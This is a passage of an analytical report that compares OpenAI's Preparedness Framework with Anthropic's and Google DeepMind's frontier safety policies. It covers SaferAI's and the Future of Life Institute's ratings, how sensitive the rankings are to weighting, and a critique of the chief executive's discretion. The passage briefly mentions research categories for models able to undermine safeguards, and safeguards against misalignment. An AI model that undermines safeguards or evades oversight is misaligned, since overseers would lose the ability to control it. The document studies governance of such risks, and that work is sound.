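### What stayed OpenAI's own

Five features of OpenAI's framework have no direct equivalent in Anthropic's or Google's current texts, but most are less original when compared with older versions and other companies' frameworks.

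#### The scorecard

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind published a table grading each model in each category, before and after mitigation. Microsoft, however, grades tracked capabilities low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in 2023. Under Microsoft's framework, a model reaches medium for CBRN weapons if it gives an existing expert some help with a known threat, which is nearly the same as OpenAI's 2023 definition. Microsoft probably borrowed the scale, since it is a close partner of OpenAI and published its framework later. It was still using the scale in December 2025, eight months after OpenAI had dropped the two lower grades.

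#### The five criteria

Neither rival has a comparable list, but only the measurability criterion and the particular combination are OpenAI's own.

#### Research Categories

Anthropic had a smaller version of this idea six months earlier. Its October 2024 policy listed abilities, including cyber operations, that needed investigation but had no threshold yet. Google labels its manipulation threshold exploratory and had an exploratory misalignment domain until April 2026. OpenAI's version is distinctive because it also sets out a possible response for each ability. For example, if a model is High in a Tracked Category and is good at undermining safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would withstand that ability.

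#### The numerical definition of harm

Anthropic put numbers on severe harm before OpenAI did. Its 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's first framework, published three months later, used the same dollar figure but referred only to "many" deaths or severe injuries. OpenAI added "thousands" in 2025. Anthropic has since dropped its figures, so OpenAI is now the only one of the three companies whose voluntary framework puts a number on severe harm.

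#### The "more protective" condition

The best-supported claim is that only OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay stronger than a careless rival's if it lowers them. Google comes closest to a similar condition, since its misuse rules give the example of a rival's model with safeguards "less effective at preventing misuse" than Google's own. But that is only one factor for Google's reviewers to weigh.

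OpenAI also had a distinctive practice of running safety drills to check how well the company would cope with an emergency. The forum post that praised its testing interval also welcomed these drills. Anthropic may have taken the idea from OpenAI when it promised exercises for incident scenarios in October 2024. Six months later, OpenAI made drills a lower priority, saying that continuously trying to break its safeguards was more durable. Those attempts can show whether a filter works, but they are a poor test of whether staff will recognise a warning and stop an experiment in time, which is where OpenAI's response failed before the Hugging Face breach.

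## How outside graders rank the three frameworks

Two outside graders have scored all three companies, and both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, gave the framework documents percentage scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the companies school grades, and one of its six domains covers their frameworks. Google DeepMind stays third under almost any change in the weights given to the grading criteria. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point in SaferAI's study, and a small change in the weights reverses their order.

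### Five parts of stringency

A stringent framework has demanding requirements, leaves little to discretion and is hard to set aside. A framework can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single score can hide these differences. The table splits stringency into five questions and shows which ratings are relevant to each.

| Part | Question | Example | Who measures it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
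| Demands | What does the company have to do? | OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases a High model | SaferAI, in most of its criteria |
| Precision | Could an outsider tell whether the company had done it? | "Sufficiently minimize" has no number attached | SaferAI, in its criteria on thresholds and acceptable risk |
| Discretion | How much can the company decide case by case? | OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision | SaferAI, by marking down words such as "may" |
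| Enforceability | Who can make the company comply, and how easily can it change the rule? | OpenAI's chief executive can amend the framework unless the board objects | SaferAI, partly, in its governance criteria |
| Compliance | Did the company keep its promise? | Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late | The Future of Life Institute, partly |

Whether a company follows its own framework is the hardest thing to grade from outside. According to SaferAI's study, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A grader who looked only at the framework would have given xAI credit for the promise.

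SaferAI also checks whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could earn marks for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that models would do harm before reaching it.

### How SaferAI scores the documents

SaferAI published its first ratings of six AI companies' risk management in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, and was rated "moderate", while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both rated "weak", according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI wrote in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that it had adapted methods from industries with decades of experience, and that a "strong" rating required a score above 4.

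By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to percentages and 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, so OpenAI had moved well ahead of Google DeepMind. The two editions aren't really comparable, though, because in 2024 SaferAI counted everything a company published, including research papers and system cards. It now counts only the framework, partly because the old method favoured large companies that publish a lot. A company with plenty of safety research and a thin framework could therefore have dropped in the ratings without changing its practices.

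The December 2025 study gives the fullest account of the method. It covers twelve companies and takes its criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapts risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and which measurable thresholds follow from that
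- risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they keep working
- risk governance: who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the company discloses

One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another governance, and two more then reviewed everything. Each criterion is scored from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the practice, to 100%, if it describes the practice to the highest standard. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, so a reader who disagrees can find the passage in dispute.

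The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
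| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

OpenAI scored highest of the twelve companies in the first two dimensions, and Anthropic scored highest in the other two. This suggests that OpenAI better described which dangers it worries about and when it will act, and that Anthropic better described who checks that the company follows through.

#### Where OpenAI gained and lost points

The individual criteria show a much sharper contrast between the companies than the totals do.

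| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Tests thorough enough to match what attackers could draw out of a model | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Defined aims for safeguards against misuse | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Defined aims for safeguards against misalignment | 10% | 50% | 25% |
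| A policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| A set frequency for evaluations | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| An executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| An oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| A defined security goal for each capability threshold | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Ways for staff to speak up safely | 90% | 25% | 0% |

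SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory committee, even though the chief executive can overrule the committee or decide without it. The criterion is an expert body that meets regularly and advises management, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits that description. SaferAI accounted for the chief executive's power under a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, where OpenAI scored 50%. A reader interested in who can stop a release would probably give that criterion more weight than the existence of a committee.

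SaferAI gave Google DeepMind no credit for its Launch Review forum because the company's framework doesn't mention it, even though the forum may have more power than OpenAI's advisers.

OpenAI scored zero for evaluation frequency because it chose to tie testing to deployments. The computing-power trigger in its 2023 framework would presumably have earned some marks. Anthropic was the only company to set both a time interval and a computing-power trigger. OpenAI's 10% for security goals reflects the gap that ailabwatch had criticized in its list of security practices.

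All three companies scored badly on several criteria that are very important to stringency. None of the twelve companies graded promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. None set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so the highest score on that criterion was 10%. None had a real process for finding kinds of risk it hadn't already listed, although OpenAI's first framework had included a workstream for this.

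SaferAI also lowered Google DeepMind's scores for each of four changes the company made when it moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantially accelerated AI research, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds into one, removed the names of its councils, and began to take competitors' models into account when judging its own. SaferAI still praises the company in its summary table for the three councils it no longer names, which looks like an error left over from an earlier edition.

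### One percentage point

SaferAI weighted its four dimensions equally, which is a reasonable default but isn't based on any measurement. Readers might give governance less weight if they consider a company's description of its own committees weak evidence, or more if they think thresholds are useless unless somebody enforces them. The next table shows the totals with different weights on governance and the remaining weight split equally among the other three dimensions. These totals are calculated from SaferAI's rounded scores, so they may be off by a fraction of a point.

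| Weight on governance | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 29.3% | 32.7% | 23.3% |
| 10% | 31.3% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| 25%, as published | 34.3% | 33.3% | 20.5% |
| 40% | 37.2% | 33.6% | 18.8% |

OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic if governance counts for less than about 19% of the total, and lower if it counts for more. OpenAI also leads slightly, 32.2% to 31.6%, if risk analysis and evaluation counts for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each. That dimension comes closest to measuring precision, so a grader who cared most about precise thresholds would have ranked OpenAI first.

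No weighting of the four dimensions would put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, because it scored lower in all of them. It could at best tie with Anthropic, and only if risk analysis and evaluation got all the weight. It does lead on some narrower points, scoring 63% for stating how secure a model should be at each threshold, compared with 30% for Anthropic and 5% for OpenAI, largely because it refers to the RAND Corporation's security levels. It also gave the best explanation of why its thresholds and safeguards belong together. But it scored only 25% for describing the security measures themselves, compared with 40% for each of the others, and the RAND levels are recommendations that it can depart from.

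A single criterion, evaluation frequency, is enough to account for roughly all of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic scored 100% on it and OpenAI scored 0%. The criterion makes up a quarter of the section on monitoring capabilities, which is 40% of the section on monitoring, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. It therefore carries 1.25% of the total weight and gives Anthropic a 1.25-point advantage.

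The scores also depend on judgement. Each of the 65 criteria carries about 1.5% of the total on average. Moving one average criterion from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) adds about 0.4 points to a company's score, so three such decisions could erase the lead. SaferAI's reviewers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent with one another, but it doesn't show how much a separate team's scores would have differed.

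The fairest reading is that Anthropic and OpenAI tied in 2025 and that Google DeepMind was well behind both.

#### The distance to full marks

Anthropic and OpenAI scored much closer to each other than to full marks. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Full marks may be too much to expect, because SaferAI based its aspirational standard on industries that had decades to develop theirs. SaferAI therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic, if it matched the best existing practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

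OpenAI could have gained much of that by copying Anthropic's evaluation schedule, protection for staff who report breaches and compliance reviews, and Google DeepMind's security levels. None of these would have required new science, though some would have reduced the chief executive's freedom.

All three companies scored poorly on stating how much risk they will accept. On the only part of the study that measures this directly, OpenAI scored 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 4%. OpenAI did better mainly because it quantifies severe harm, but it still lost most of the marks because it doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

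#### After Anthropic's rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI had graded, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The study mentions the new version, but its scores don't reflect the change.

In the published weights, the policy on halting development accounts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. If version 3 scored 10% on this item, the same as Google DeepMind, and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points and fall just behind OpenAI. But Anthropic also added Risk Reports, wider access for staff and outside reviews that are sometimes compulsory, which would probably earn marks elsewhere. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the 2025 percentages are best treated as a record of the older texts.

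Google DeepMind has also replaced the version that SaferAI graded, though version 3.1 still doesn't name who decides. Of the three documents in the study, only OpenAI's is still in force.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, particularly AI. Its index is broader than SaferAI's study because it grades companies rather than documents. Staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave it to a panel of seven experts. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; machine-learning researchers Sharon Li and David Krueger; and Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford.

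Each expert graded only the domains that suited their background, using letters from A+ (worth 4.3 points) to F (0). They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
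| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The safety frameworks row is the most relevant to stringency, and it gives the same order as the overall score. The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework had the most detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models. They also credited it for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and outside checks. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group and for leaving room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They credited Google DeepMind for using RAND's security levels but marked it down because it was unclear who had authority to decide.

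The Institute's recommendations to OpenAI are more useful than its grade. It wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the advisers, make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside, and promise to notify authorities when a model crosses one. It also asks OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

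Weighting the domains differently would make little difference to this ranking. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic only in risk assessment, and their letter grades there were the same. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. Anthropic led every domain in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

The letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others, so the numerical scores are a better guide. The Institute's summary table gives OpenAI a C overall, down from a C+ in the previous edition, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported it that way. But the text of the index lists the same score, 2.28, as a C+. OpenAI scored 0.38 points below Anthropic, about one grade step, such as from B- to C+. Anthropic was 1.34 points short of an A.

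#### What the panel had in front of it

The panel reviewed newer documents than SaferAI had, including version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, so it graded Anthropic after the company had dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel as a whole still gave Anthropic its highest grade for frameworks, so the experts must have thought that the policy's detail and outside checks made up for the retreat, or that the other two companies were no better on pausing.

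The index groups OpenAI with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. That seems a little harsh on OpenAI. Its competitor clause makes its safeguards negotiable, but it has kept a rule to halt development at the Critical threshold. Anthropic has no equivalent rule based on a model's abilities alone.

An uneven choice of documents may also have counted against OpenAI. The panel's sheets on risk identification and risk analysis list both Anthropic's voluntary policy and the separate one it wrote to comply with the law, but only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI. OpenAI had published its own compliance document in May, before the panel's cutoff for evidence. That document's tiers for loss of control and its rules on accepting risk would both have been relevant. SaferAI avoided the problem by grading only Anthropic's voluntary policy,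 which it considered the more comprehensive of Anthropic's two documents.

The grades are also based on evidence from before the summer's most important events: the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run, and the release of Astra at Critical. Those events might have raised or lowered OpenAI's grade, since the breach exposed weak controls and the pause was a costly precaution.

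#### How much compliance the index can see

Unlike SaferAI's study, the index covers some of what companies actually do. Its risk assessment domain is based on tests companies have run on their current models, not tests they have promised. Its reviewers also compared companies' whistleblowing policies with how they had treated people who spoke up, and thought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records fell short of their policies.

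The Institute can't verify most of this, however, so it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well they protect their models' weights, because they disclose too little. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered a survey it sent to fill some of the gaps. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

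The overall score is also a poor measure of how stringent a framework is, because it covers matters outside the framework, such as how a company protects users' privacy, marks AI-generated content and supplies the military. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether the company filled in the Institute's own survey, and another is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

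### How independent the ratings are

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank the three companies in the same order, but their ratings are not fully independent. The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence it had gathered on each company. The institute's panel gave its own grades, but if SaferAI's categories favour a certain kind of document, such as one with a named risk officer and an audit, both ratings will tend to favour it.

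SaferAI has an interest in the results too. It grades companies against its own account of good risk management, and it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third in the study, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI disclosed its role, which doesn't directly affect how OpenAI compares with Anthropic. But G42's rank suggests that a company can do well by writing its framework with the criteria in mind. The Institute selected panel members who had no conflicts of interest, but some have strong public positions. Sneha Revanur, for example, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

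The graders disagree more about the companies below the top two. SaferAI's study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Institute ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta, and so did ailabwatch's scorecard, by 20% to 5%. SaferAI attributes the difference to what each grader counts. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, for example on threat scenarios, while the other two graders also gave credit for things such as research and model cards. Google DeepMind's low score in SaferAI's study is therefore good evidence that its framework is vague, but much weaker evidence that the company is careless.

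The three companies do equally well on simpler tests. All three had every element METR looked for in its survey, and all three have published a framework, as they promised in Seoul in 2024. Six of the other signatories had still not done so when SaferAI checked. In Seoul, the companies also committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. SaferAI scored the three between 4% and 16% on risk tolerance, which suggests that they have barely begun to set such thresholds in a way outsiders could check.

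### The claim that OpenAI guarantees nothing

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (September 2025) criticizes version 2 of OpenAI's framework using affordance analysis, but doesn't give it a score. An affordance is what an object makes possible, easy or hard for its users. For example, a speed bump discourages drivers from speeding, while a locked gate keeps them from passing. Affordance analysis of a policy classifies each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages or allows an action.

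The study has three main findings:

- OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. It doesn't guarantee the resources, time or independence that an evaluation would need.
- It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous models unilaterally, especially if other developers do so. It requests that the board's safety committee hold the chief executive to account, but doesn't demand it.

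The study's strongest argument is about the chief executive, who decides whether safeguards are sufficient, accepts the remaining risk and can amend the framework. Nobody below the board can enforce even a rule worded as "OpenAI will require these controls" if the chief executive disagrees, so the study's title is right in that narrow sense.

The finding about medium capabilities is less convincing. OpenAI had removed the medium grade in that version, so "medium" has to mean any capability below High. According to the study, such capabilities have allegedly already contributed to numerous deaths. Those deaths would be serious, but OpenAI leaves harms below its definition of severe harm to other policies. Leaving those harms out of the framework doesn't amount to permitting them, though its scope is arguably too narrow.

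The analysis also covers only the framework's text, so it can't predict what OpenAI will do. The text didn't require OpenAI to guarantee any particular mitigation for Astra. OpenAI still restricted access and delayed some of the training, but the text would have allowed it to do less.

Since the study came out, the restructuring agreements have given the board's safety committee the power to halt a release, which is much more than a request for accountability. California has also been able, since January 2026, to fine companies up to $1 million per violation for breaking the frameworks they publish under state law. That is a small sum for OpenAI, and its compliance document leaves out some of the Preparedness Framework's rules, but some of its promises are no longer purely voluntary.

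#### The same test for Anthropic and Google

All three companies can amend their own frameworks, so none has guaranteed a safeguard that it can't later remove. By that standard, the criticism of OpenAI in the paper's title applies to voluntary frameworks in general.

The companies differ on the other findings. Anthropic's chief executive needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement, so the policy doesn't allow one person to release a dangerous model alone. Anthropic also requires itself to do some things on a fixed schedule, most importantly a Risk Report every three to six months, and an employee or outsider can easily tell if one is late. Anthropic would do no better than OpenAI on the range of risks covered, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its strictest safeguards would count as requests at most, because Anthropic addresses them to the whole industry and doesn't promise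 to follow them on its own.

Google's framework would probably rank last. It requires a governance function to accept the remaining risk before Google releases a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. But its security levels are recommendations, and Google may update a safety case if it thinks this necessary and carries out much of its risk management "as appropriate". The chief executive has no override, but this adds little protection because the framework doesn't name the reviewers.

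OpenAI is easier to criticize on this point partly because it wrote down who has the final say. SaferAI rewards this openness, scoring OpenAI's description of its governance at 75% and Google DeepMind's at 10%, while the affordance analysis treats the power that OpenAI disclosed as a fault. Both assessments are reasonable, because a framework becomes more precise when it names the decision-maker but more discretionary when it gives that person the last word.
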